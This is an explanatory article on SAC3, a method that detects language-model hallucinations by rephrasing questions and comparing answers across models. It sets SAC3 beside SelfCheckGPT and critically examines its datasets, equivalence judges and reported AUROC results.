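# SAC3: detecting language-model hallucinations by rephrasing the question and asking a second model

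## Why asking the same question again misses some errors

SAC3, short for semantic-aware cross-check consistency, is a method for judging whether a language model's answer is a hallucination when the person checking it can see only text. Researchers use "hallucination" in several senses; here it means a fluent answer that is factually wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues published the method in *SAC3* (2023), in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on natural-language processing. Three of the five researchers worked at the financial software company Intuit and two at Vanderbilt University.

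SAC3 grew out of a simpler check, which is to ask the same model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This catches many errors but misses others, which SAC3 is meant to catch.

### What a user can see

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to show why these probabilities matter. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that met the footballer many times in its training text will put most of the probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally plausible, and whichever one the model picks may well be wrong. The usual measure of how widely the probability spreads is entropy:

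H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), summed over all tokens w

The entropy H is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 3 bits when eight tokens share it equally. Wrong statements tend to occur where H is high.

However, a commercial model may offer only black-box access, where the user gets just the finished text. Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples in 2023. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares hallucination detectors, contrasts this with gray-box access, where the user also gets token probabilities, and white-box access, where the user can also read the model's internal states.

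When a model's probabilities are unavailable, one option is to feed its text to an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Manakul and colleagues found that this worked noticeably worse than using the original model's probabilities, probably because models phrase things differently and each assigns low probability to another's phrasing. Sampling many answers to the same question from the original model works better. The share of answers that make a given claim is an estimate of the probability that the model will make it.

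Comparing repeated answers to the same question can reveal errors only if the answers can vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much they do. The model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% move to about 94% and 6%. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Detectors that compare answers this way therefore use a temperature of 0 for the answer under test and a higher one for the answers they compare it with.

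### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT is based on the idea that facts a model has learned will recur from sample to sample, while invented ones will vary and contradict each other. Manakul and colleagues tested it on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. They had it write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about individual people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand; 73% contained an error. For each article, they generated 20 more versions at temperature 1.0. In the most accurate variant of the method, a language model judges whether each of the 20 versions supports a given sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average.

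SelfCheckGPT measured success by AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags, and the area summarizes the trade-off between them across all thresholds. Random guessing scores the percentage of sentences that are false, which was 73 here. SelfCheckGPT, which was meant to replace measures based on the model's own token probabilities, scored 93.4, while the best such measure for GPT-3 scored 87.5. On the reverse task of picking out true sentences, where guessing scores 27, SelfCheckGPT scored 67.1 and the best token-probability measure scored 54.0.

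It did so in a favourable setting, though, because a model that makes up a biography has hundreds of dates, employers and home towns to choose from, and two made-up versions will seldom match. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a wrong answer has much less room to vary.

### The SC2 score

Zhang and colleagues took the same idea, fitted it to question answering and used it as their baseline under the name SC2, for self-checking consistency. The procedure starts from a question and the answer under test. The target model, meaning the model whose answer is under test, then answers the same question n more times at temperature 1.0 (ten times in their experiments). A prompted language model, the equivalence judge, compares the original question and answer with each new pair and decides whether the two mean the same. Each comparison gives a vote c, which is 0 for agreement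 and 1 for disagreement, and the score is the mean:

SC2 = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Zhang and colleagues call this a consistency score, but a higher value means less consistency. A score of 0 means that every new answer agreed with the original, and 1 means that none did. A score above a threshold, 0.5 in part of their tests, marks the answer as a likely hallucination.

Zhang, Li and colleagues' code page for *SAC³* (2023) gives the example question "is 3691 a prime number?" and tests the wrong answer "No, it is not a prime number". Five new answers come from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that then powered ChatGPT. Four state that 3691 is prime, while the fourth in the sequence states that it is divisible by 7 and 17, neither of which divides it. Each answer that contradicts the tested one counts as 1, so the votes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and the score is 4/5 = 0.8, which means resampling catches the error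 here.

This error was easy to catch because the model evidently didn't usually give that answer. The example code supplies the wrong answer as fixed text, and four of the five resamples contradict it. The SAC3 paper uses the same number for a harder case. The original answer is again no, with 7 and 13 as the supposed divisors, and all three resamples repeat the no. One of them replaces 13 with 19, but the conclusion is the same, so the formula gives the false answer a score of 0, the best possible.

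Drawing more samples would not help much with a case like that. As n grows, SC2 approaches the probability that a fresh answer from the same model differs from the original, so extra samples only make the estimate of that probability more precise. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the score for that answer will approach 0.05, and in about 60% of runs with ten resamples, all ten will agree with it. The formula measures only whether answers agree, so using it to detect false answers depends on the assumption that false answers vary.

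### A missed error and a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample to each half of that premise. The first is the question "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" Pi is about 3.14, so the answer is yes, but ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong answer. Because the samples agree, the score is low and the check passes a false answer. In a later talk, MLOps Community's *Reliable Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiaxin Zhang called this a classic trick question and was unsure whether newer models still failed it. The argument holds even if they don't, as long as every model gets some questions consistently wrong.

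The second counterexample comes from a set of questions about whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college. ChatGPT answered the question correctly at temperature 0 but gave several incorrect answers to it at a higher temperature. Because these samples contradicted the correct answer, the check would wrongly flag that answer as a hallucination.

The change of temperature largely explains how this can happen. Suppose a model gives the correct "no" a probability of 55% and the wrong "yes" 45%. At temperature 0 it will always say no. In ten resamples at temperature 1, six or more will say yes about a quarter of the time, and the score will pass 0.5. SC2 then reflects how narrowly the model favored "no", which may be useful for judging how fragile the answer is, but the score is wrong as a verdict on whether the answer is true.

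### How common repeated errors are

Two questions are enough to prove that such failures exist, but not to show how often they occur. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the missed errors. They call a wrong answer at temperature 0 a self-consistent error if every random sample has the same meaning. They drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and treated two answers as equivalent if a separate language classifier found that each implied the other. If even one sample differed in meaning, they classed the wrong answer as an inconsistent error.

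Requiring all 15 samples to agree lowers the count of self-consistent errors, since even an error that a model repeats 95% of the time would appear in all 15 less than half the time. The low temperature raises the count. If an answer depends on a single token with a probability of 90% and one rival token has the rest, a temperature of 0.5 lifts the 90% to almost 99%, and the chance of 15 matching samples rises from 21% to 83%. Some of the self-consistent errors would probably have shown some variation at the temperature of 1.0 that SelfCheckGPT and SC2 use.

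The comparison across model sizes is more interesting because the counting method stays the same. Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell steeply, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models thus make fewer mistakes, but resampling misses a greater share of them. All nine were open models, much smaller than the largest commercial systems of 2026, and the trend may not continue at that size.

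They also tested existing detectors and reported the results as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. Unlike with AUC-PR, the score for guessing does not depend on the share of wrong answers in the test. One of the detectors was semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing.

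On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy scored between 82% and 92% across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors it scored between 36% and 54%, and six of the eight results were below the 50% expected from guessing. These low scores follow almost by definition from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They chose errors whose samples all agree, so the entropy is close to 0. Correct answers sometimes vary, and their higher entropy then makes them look more suspicious than the wrong ones.

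Detectors that ignore agreement between samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. Token probabilities scored between 46% and 63% on them, so a user with access to those probabilities would still have trouble detecting these errors. Small classifiers that read the model's internal states scored highest, at 75% to 86%, when trained and tested on the same set of questions, but they also did worse than on inconsistent errors.

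In June 2026, Li and colleagues reported results for SelfCheckGPT on ordinary question answering, where both kinds of error occur together. They used eight datasets, five samples per question, and the variant in which a classifier looks for contradictions between samples. That variant had come within a point of the best one in the original test of false sentences. Its average AUROC was 73.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 62.6% on Qwen3-8B, which means that on Qwen3-8B it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about five times in eight. Perplexity, computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, did slightly better on both models, at 76.0% and 66.6%, whereas sampling had clearly beaten probabilities on GPT-3's biographies. The averages do not show how much of SelfCheckGPT's shortfall comes from repeated errors and how much from false alarms.

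### Question-level and model-level hallucination

Asking the same question again changes only the random draw, not the wording or the model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination that this misses, one tied to the wording and one to the model. In a question-level hallucination, the model consistently gives a wrong answer to a specific question, and they report that rewording the question can produce the right answer. In the talk, Zhang attributed this partly to ambiguous or imprecise wording. Model-level hallucinations depend on the model, since models differ in which questions they get wrong. Zhang and colleagues found cases where a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not.

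These definitions classify an error by what exposes it and don't specify its cause. An error can fit both definitions. In the paper's version of the 3691 example, rewording the question and asking a second model each produced the right answer. An error would fit neither definition if it persisted through every rewording and every available model made it too. SAC3 adds a check for each kind of error. It asks the target model reworded questions, then asks another model both the original and reworded questions.

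## Rephrasing the question and comparing the answers

SAC3's first check, which puts reworded questions to the target model, produces a score called SAC3-Q, with Q for "question".

### The steps

The check starts from a question and the answer under test. Zhang and colleagues first prompt a language model to "provide k semantically equivalent questions". They then use a second prompt, "Are the following two inputs semantically equivalent?", to compare each rephrasing with the original, and drop any that gets the answer no. The target model then answers the remaining questions.

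As in SC2, the equivalence judge compares each new pair with the original one and votes 0 for agreement or 1 for disagreement. It also estimates the probability that its verdict is correct. If the target model answers each of the k rephrasings n times, and cᵢⱼ is the vote on answer i to rephrasing j, then:

SAC3-Q = Σ cᵢⱼ / (n × k), summed over all the answers

The paper's experiments used ten rephrasings and one answer to each, so the score is the mean of ten votes. When the filter removes some rephrasings, k has to be the number that remain.

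Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for rephrasing and judging, and in their example code the target model also answers the rephrasings at temperature 0. SC2 couldn't work at temperature 0 because its resampled answers would hardly vary. SAC3-Q gets its variation from the wording instead, so it avoids false alarms from random sampling. But rewording also shifts the model's probabilities, and a small shift is enough to flip an answer the model only narrowly favors.

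### Why the judge sees the questions

Two opposite answers can mean the same thing if the questions differ. For example, 3691 is prime, so the correct answer to "Is 3691 a prime number?" is yes, while the correct answer to the rephrasing "Are there any factors of 3691 other than 1 and itself?" is no.

Suppose the target model wrongly answers "no" to the original question and correctly answers "no" to the rephrasing. A judge given only the answers would count this as agreement and miss the error. When the judge is also given the questions, the first question-answer pair means that 3691 is not prime and the second means that it is, so the vote is 1.

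The example on Zhang and colleagues' code page differs from this design because its scoring call receives the original question, the answer under test and the new answers, but not the rephrasings. A bare "no" to the rephrased question about factors would therefore look like a "no" to the original question. This is less of a problem when the target model writes out its conclusion in full.

### The 3691 example

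The paper's version of the example has three rephrasings: "Is the number 3691 prime?", "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The target model answers yes to all three. Each answer contradicts the original "no", so the SAC3-Q score is 3/3 = 1, compared with an SC2 score of 0.

The run on the code page uses gpt-3.5-turbo for rephrasing, answering and judging. It generates the rephrasings at temperature 1.0, and the page lists no separate filtering step.

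| Rephrasing | Reply, in short | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and itself? | Yes, it is prime | 1 |
| Are there any factors of 3691 other than 1 and itself? | Cannot factorize it by hand; if it has other factors, it is not prime | 0 |
| Does 3691 belong to the set of prime numbers? | No, it is divisible by 7 and 527 | 0 |
| Is 3691 indivisible except by 1 and itself? | Yes, it is prime | 1 |
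| Is 3691 not evenly divisible by any number other than 1 and itself? | No other number divides it evenly, so it is prime | 1 |

The score is 3/5 = 0.6, lower than the 0.8 that plain resampling gave for the same wrong answer. Both scores are above 0.5, so both checks would flag the answer. The third reply is wrong, since 7 × 527 is 3,689, but its vote of 0 is correct because the reply agrees with the answer being tested.

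The second vote is harder to defend. The judge counted the reply as agreeing with "not prime", but the reply leaves open whether 3691 has other factors, so it neither supports nor contradicts that answer. Counting it as disagreement would raise the score to 0.8, and leaving it out would give 0.75. Even 0.8 only ties with resampling, so this run illustrates the procedure but shows no advantage.

In one of the paper's examples, a hedge is instead counted as disagreement. The answer under test names Quentin Burdick as a North Dakota senator who attended MIT, but when given a rephrased question, the target model replies that it is not aware of any such senator. Counting this as disagreement is reasonable, because "not aware of any" leans towards no. But the judge's prompt has no rule for hedges, and a vote must be 0 or 1. SelfCheckGPT scores an unclear reply as 0.5, which would have made the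 score on the code page 0.7. When a target model hedges often, the SAC3-Q score depends heavily on how the judge classifies the hedges.

### Rephrasings that change the meaning

The check also assumes that the rephrasings mean the same as the original. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, tested this on mathematical theorems. They had GPT-4o reword each theorem in up to eight ways and told it to preserve the exact logical content and truth value. The worst results came from rewording the connective, such as "if" or "if and only if". Human annotators examined 15 of these rewordings and found that seven were stronger than the original theorem. For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum, but GPT-4o turned this into the claim that a number divides a sum "exactly when it divides each". That is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.

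Errors were much rarer across all the types of rewording. Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 of the 366 items in their first dataset, or 3%, and a similar share of the groups in MathCheck, a published benchmark.

If a rephrasing changes the question's meaning, SAC3-Q can flag a correct answer. When the target model correctly accepts the original theorem and correctly rejects the altered one, the two pairs disagree and the vote is 1. The filter is meant to prevent this, but its prompt gives no criteria for equivalence. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a more detailed filtering prompt, which excludes any rephrasing that adds a question, condition or piece of information, or that changes a key fact such as a name, date, number or relationship. "Exactly when" breaks this rule because it adds a claim, but the filtering model still has to detect the addition.

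Thomas and Thomas found bad rewordings another way, by looking for those that at least six of nine models answered incorrectly after answering the original question correctly. This works for building a benchmark, where the correct answers are known, but a SAC3 user doesn't have them.

### Correct rephrasings that flip correct answers

Models also change correct answers when the rewording is sound. Thomas and Thomas took 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording, and counted how often at least one sound rewording led a model to the wrong answer. This happened for between 4.7% of the theorems (DeepSeek V3) and 41.9% (Claude Haiku 4.5). One changed answer among seven rephrasings would add only 1/7, or about 0.14, to SAC3-Q, so many of these correct answers would stay below a threshold of 0.5. Their higher scores would still make them harder to distinguish from wrong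 answers.

Most of the flips were repeatable. Thomas and Thomas sampled eight answers to each item at temperature 0.7. Haiku flipped on 37.5% of the theorems it knew, and on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, it gave the wrong answer to a rewording at least three-quarters of the time. So asking the same rephrasing again would add little, which supports the SAC3 paper's choice of one answer per rephrasing.

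The kind of rewording matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted that the square root of a real number is greater than or equal to 0, but rejected that 0 is less than or equal to the square root. GPT-4o made no errors on rewordings of this kind, but it failed on 10% of those that replaced a term with its definition. SAC3's prompt doesn't specify which kinds to write, so the score depends partly on which ones the model produces.

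*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answered the original question correctly and a rephrasing incorrectly, but in many cases did the reverse. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5%, although results on individual questions changed much more. Rephrasing therefore doesn't generally make a question easier to answer. For SAC3-Q to be useful, wrong answers must change more often than right ones when a question is rephrased.

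### Faults in the equivalence judge

Zhang and colleagues specify that the judge should be reflexive (every pair is equivalent to itself), symmetric (swapping the two pairs doesn't change the verdict) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). A judge like this could sort answers into groups that each have one meaning, but prompting a model to compare two pairs doesn't guarantee any of these properties.

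*Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT* (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2023) measured how often models broke such rules. The models judged whether the two sentences in each of 200 pairs meant the same thing, then judged again with the order reversed. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 13.0% of the pairs and GPT-4 on 11.0%. When judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, ChatGPT broke transitivity 12.3% of the time and GPT-4 3.6%.

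They also replaced one sentence in a pair with a paraphrase written by the model. ChatGPT's verdict changed more than 10% of the time on every task they tried. Either the paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the model had treated an equivalent sentence differently. Both problems would matter for SAC3, where the same model may write the rephrasings and judge the results.

These models are old, and newer judges may well do better. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer intransitive judgments with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, although GPT-4o still tended to favor the first response. The models in that study chose the better of two responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging equivalence.

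A stronger judge wouldn't remove every problem with transitivity, because some answers are vague. "He died around 1900" may fairly match both "he died in 1899" and "he died in 1901", which contradict each other. SAC3-Q compares each new answer only with the original, so it would give the vague answer a score of 0 and miss the contradiction.

Occasional mistakes by the judge have a limited effect on the score if they are independent. With a 10% error rate, an answer that every rephrasing supports would score 0.1 on average, and with ten votes its score would very rarely exceed 0.5. However, the original pair appears in all ten comparisons, so if the judge misreads that pair, it may get many of the votes wrong.

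### Errors that survive rephrasing

If the target model gives the same wrong answer to every wording, a perfect judge will vote 0 each time and SAC3-Q will be 0, the same as for a correct answer that never changes. Adding more rephrasings of the same kind won't help. Thomas and Thomas make the same point about their own measure of variation across rewordings, which is zero whenever a model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong.

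*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an error that still left a trace inside the model. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, kept giving the same wrong answer to a math question while its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A user with only black-box access can't see that state, so they would need a source other than the target model's answers to expose the error.

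### How many rephrasings to use

More rephrasings make the score finer but require more model calls. With ten rephrasings, the basic procedure takes one call to write them and ten calls each to filter, answer and judge, or 31 in total. SC2 with ten resamples takes 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest having the judge make all its comparisons in one call to reduce the total.

They also varied k from 2 to 10. Detection improved as k rose, but the gains became small after about five rephrasings, and they recommend two to four as a compromise between detection and computation. With two rephrasings and one answer to each, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so many right and wrong answers will get the same score. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), a later comparison of detectors, used two rephrasings in its test of SAC3-Q to save computation, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

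A small k can be enough to compare detectors over many questions, but it gives little information about any one question. Thomas and Thomas calculated that with seven rewordings, the share a model gets right could be off by as much as 0.51 at 95% confidence. Reducing that error to 0.2 would take at least 46 rewordings. These are worst-case bounds that treat the rewordings as independent draws. Still, with only a few rewordings, the difference between scores of 0.4 and 0.6 on a single question may not mean much.

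The code page reports a separate test of FastSAC3, a version that runs the sampling and the comparisons in parallel. The test used 100 items based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Samples | Time per question | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.23 s | 0.682 |
| 5 | 2.30 s | 0.671 |
| 10 | 4.01 s | 0.678 |
| 15 | 5.45 s | 0.680 |

Going from 3 to 15 samples made the check about two and a half times slower and didn't improve detection. With 100 items, the differences in AUROC are too small to mean anything, because the standard error is about 0.05 if half the answers are wrong.

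All four results are well below the 81.3% that the paper reports for SAC3-Q on its HotpotQA data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 13 points, but different data might. Zhang and colleagues labelled answers from gpt-3.5-turbo by hand for the paper, whereas their code page links the dataset to HaluEval, a separate hallucination benchmark, so the two tests may not have used the same answers.

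## How well rephrasing detects wrong answers

Most of the evidence for SAC3-Q comes from Zhang and colleagues' original paper, which compared it with SC2 on four sets of questions. SAC3-Q was almost perfect on two of them and beat SC2 by several points on the other two. The near-perfect results are less informative, because all the questions within each of those two sets have the same correct answer.

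### The four datasets

Two of the sets come from another group's paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The first asks whether a number is prime, for 500 randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the correct answer is always yes. The second has 500 questions about whether a given US state ever had a senator who attended a given college. To write them, the group paired every state with twelve colleges and removed the pairs for which such a senator existed, so the correct answer is always no.

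This design suited its original purpose of studying how models defend their own mistakes. A model that wrongly denies that a number is prime will usually offer a false factorization, which is easy to check. The group also chose questions that it expected models to get wrong. ChatGPT answered yes or no before any reasoning 98% of the time, then justified that answer. On the prime-number questions, it was wrong 67.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 62.4% at temperature 0.9.

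For the SAC3 tests, Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves instead of using the answers that models gave to these questions. They used "No, it is not a prime number" for every prime, and "yes" followed by a restatement of the question for every senator question.

The other two sets contain real model answers. For one, gpt-3.5-turbo answered 250 questions from HotpotQA, and each answer was labelled by hand against the reference answer. The other was built in the same way from 250 questions in NQ-open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The correct answers in these sets differ from question to question, so a model can't do well by repeating one reply.

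### Scores on the four sets

With gpt-3.5-turbo as the target model and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, SC2 had an AUROC of 65.9% on the prime-number questions, compared with 99.4% for SAC3-Q. On the senator questions, SC2 had 56.1% and SAC3-Q had 99.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested sets containing only wrong answers and counted how many scored above 0.5. They also tried GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 as target models. Each cell below gives the SC2 result, then the SAC3-Q result. The prime and senator columns show the percentage of wrong answers detected, and the other two show AUROC.

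| Target model | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 48.2 → 93.2 | 29.6 → 97.0 | 74.2 → 81.3 | 70.5 → 77.2 |
| GPT-4 | 38.3 → 91.1 | 18.4 → 61.6 | 79.7 → 87.2 | 76.3 → 82.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 26.9 → 90.3 | 19.2 → 66.3 | 75.8 → 82.8 | 67.9 → 72.7 |

The paper labels all of these figures as accuracies and describes the comparison as using balanced sets. But the gpt-3.5-turbo row matches figures from elsewhere in the paper, which show that the first two columns are accuracies on wrong answers only and the last two are AUROCs. The introduction similarly gives 97.0% as an AUROC, although it is the accuracy on senators. The AUROC was 99.7%, so this error makes the method look slightly worse. Neither error changes which method came out ahead, but the table's labels could mislead a reader who compares GPT-4's 61.6 on senators, an accuracy, with its 87.2 on HotpotQA,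 an AUROC.

Accuracy on wrong answers also doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that flags every answer would reach 100%. The balanced tests rule this out for gpt-3.5-turbo, because an AUROC above 99% requires wrong answers to score higher than right ones almost always. The paper reports no balanced AUROC for GPT-4 or PaLM 2 on the primes or senators.

### A fixed answer can look like detection

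Suppose a model answers yes to every question about whether a number is prime. In the prime set, the wrong answer under test is always no, so the answer to every rephrasing disagrees with it and the SAC3-Q score is 1. Every right answer scores 0, so the AUROC is 100%, although the model has done no arithmetic. A model that always responds "I know of no such senator" would produce the same AUROC on the senator set.

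If the model calls a prime number prime in a share p of its replies to the rephrasings, and the judge makes no mistakes, the wrong answer ("not prime") gets a score of p and the right answer gets 1 − p. SAC3-Q's result on the primes therefore depends only on how often the target model calls these numbers prime when the question is reworded. An AUROC of 99.4% means that, for nearly all the numbers, it did so in most of its replies. The rewording may have helped the model use knowledge that the original question did not bring out, or it may have changed the model's default answer from no to yes.

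For the primes, a changed default seems more likely, because gpt-3.5-turbo had little relevant ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested models on 500 primes from the same source and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. When asked for a bare yes or no, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was right 50.5% of the time and the June version 60.4% (guessing gives 50%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the June version to 76.2% but left the March version at 49.6%. Rephrasings that mention divisors might also prompt a model to check some, but in the SAC3 paper's 3691 example, the replies to the rephrasings are single sentences that show no working.

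An earlier version of that study had the same problem. It tested only primes, and GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at recognizing them between March and June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composites and found that the March model called almost every number prime, while the June model called almost every number composite. GPT-4's default answer had changed, but there was no sign that it had lost any ability. GPT-3.5 had instead shifted towards calling numbers prime. The SAC3 paper identifies its target model only as gpt-3.5-turbo, a name that covered both the March and June versions.

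Testing on composite numbers would distinguish between the two explanations for SAC3-Q as well. For a composite, the right answer is no and the wrong answer is yes. If the model called every number prime, SAC3-Q would give wrong answers a score of 0 and right answers a score of 1, for an AUROC of 0%. On an equal mix of primes and composites, the AUROC would be 50%, the same as guessing. If rephrasing helped the model tell primes from composites, the AUROC would stay high on the mix.

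The choice of composites also affects the test's difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same range, where more than half of all composites are even. That probably made their revised test easier and may explain why they judged the June version of GPT-3.5 more favorably than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

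For the senator questions, the obvious control is to restore the state-college pairs that the original group removed. In the SAC3 paper's North Dakota example, both denials included a disclaimer about the model's limited information. A model could give such a reply about any state and college, even if a matching senator existed.

The results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are evidence that these models do not always answer no to the rephrased questions. On more than a third of the senator questions with GPT-4, at least half of the replies to the rephrasings agreed with the incorrect yes. Rephrasing still raised GPT-4's detection rate from 18.4% to 61.6%, but without questions whose correct answer is yes, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from better recall.

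*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a related problem on multiple-choice questions, where uncertainty-based detectors tracked the consistency of answers more closely than their correctness.

### Wrong answers the model didn't write

Ready-made answers can also let a detector score well from their wording alone. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets used to test hallucination detectors, four of which put both a correct and a false answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a measure based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper is mainly concerned with detectors that read a model's internal states, which SAC3-Q does not do. But the prime set is even more extreme than HaluEval, since a rule that flags every "no" would be perfect on it.

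Zhang and colleagues defended their synthetic answers by noting that most of gpt-3.5-turbo's own replies to these questions were also a plain yes or no, and by arguing that a good detector should be able to judge an answer regardless of its source. Both points are reasonable, but the test still doesn't represent normal use, where the answer being checked comes from the target model and the wrong answers are ones that the model tends to give. The synthetic sets also include questions that the model would have answered correctly, and on those, resampling and rephrasing should both expose the wrong answer easily. A better test would keep only the questions that the target model got wrong at temperature 0.

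The comparison on the senator questions may also depend on the model version. When Zhang, Press and colleagues tested ChatGPT on these questions at temperature 0.9, it gave the wrong yes only 32.6% of the time. Most resampled answers should therefore contradict a supplied yes, and SC2 should detect roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers. In the SAC3 paper, SC2 detected only 29.6%. A different version of the model could explain the gap, as could mistakes by the equivalence judge. The GPT-4 results are more consistent. GPT-4 was wrong 84.6% of the time at temperature 0.9, so SC2 should detect about 15% of its wrong answers, and it detected 18.4%.

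Zhang, Press and colleagues also found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions eliminated both models' errors on the senators and cut the error rate on the primes to 0.4% for ChatGPT and 7.4% for GPT-4. Every number in the primes set is prime, so the lower rates could partly reflect a change in the models' default answer. The leading models of 2026 can reason before they answer, so the two sets are a poor guide to the errors a detector would face now.

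### How certain the HotpotQA and NQ-open gains are

The hand-labelled sets are better evidence for SAC3-Q, and its gains on them are smaller. Across the three target models, SAC3-Q's AUROC was 7.0 to 7.5 points higher than SC2's on HotpotQA and 4.8 to 6.7 points higher on NQ-open.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report confidence intervals, but a standard formula gives rough estimates. With 250 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 81.3% has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 87%. SC2's 74.2% has a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the two methods had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.1 points, and the 7.1-point gain could plausibly be due to chance.

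However, both methods scored the same answers, and an answer that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.9 points, and the gain becomes fairly convincing. The actual correlation can't be worked out from the published scores. SAC3-Q did better in all six comparisons, but they reuse the same two sets of questions, so they are not independent.

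The paper also reports results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but it describes hand-labelling only for answers from gpt-3.5-turbo. If the researchers reused those answers with the other two models, GPT-4 was used to check a different model's answers, and its higher scores may partly reflect its greater accuracy on the questions themselves.

The SAC3 paper compared SAC3-Q with SC2 but not with a much simpler word-overlap baseline, which would also help in judging its results. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested such a baseline on short trivia answers from two small models. On Llama-3.2-3B, counting the words that an answer shared with resampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.836, while SelfCheckGPT's contradiction classifier scored 0.723. The intervals were wide (0.746 to 0.908 and 0.543 to 0.883), so the study treated the two as tied.

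### Later tests of rephrasing

*Consistency Is the Key*, a paper by another group, reported a much less favorable result for SAC3-Q. It introduced ConFactCheck, a detector that turns the facts in an answer into new questions, and used SAC3-Q and SelfCheckGPT as baselines. The target models themselves generated the answers being tested. The table shows AUC-PR for SAC3-Q and for the SelfCheckGPT variant in which a language model judges the samples. WebQA is a third set of factual questions.

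| Target model | Method | NQ-open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAC3-Q | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SAC3-Q | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

SAC3-Q did worse in five of the six comparisons. This nearly reverses the original result, because this variant of SelfCheckGPT works much like SC2.

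Some of SAC3-Q's AUC-PR scores may be close to what random guessing would get, which is the share of answers that are wrong. *Consistency Is the Key* reports that share only for three models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which were wrong on 54% to 65% of NQ-open questions and 60% to 69% of HotpotQA questions. If Llama and Qwen were wrong about as often, a score of 0.59 on either set would be little or no better than guessing.

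The comparison was uneven, though. SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples per question, while SAC3-Q used five according to the main text and only two rephrasings according to the appendix. The researchers also mention preset thresholds for SAC3-Q. If they used these to turn its scores into yes-or-no verdicts before computing AUC-PR, they would have lost part of the ranking. The extra samples may not have helped SelfCheckGPT much, since it scored 0.54 on WebQA with Llama with either 5 or 20 samples. But that was the only comparison SelfCheckGPT lost, so the result may not be typical.

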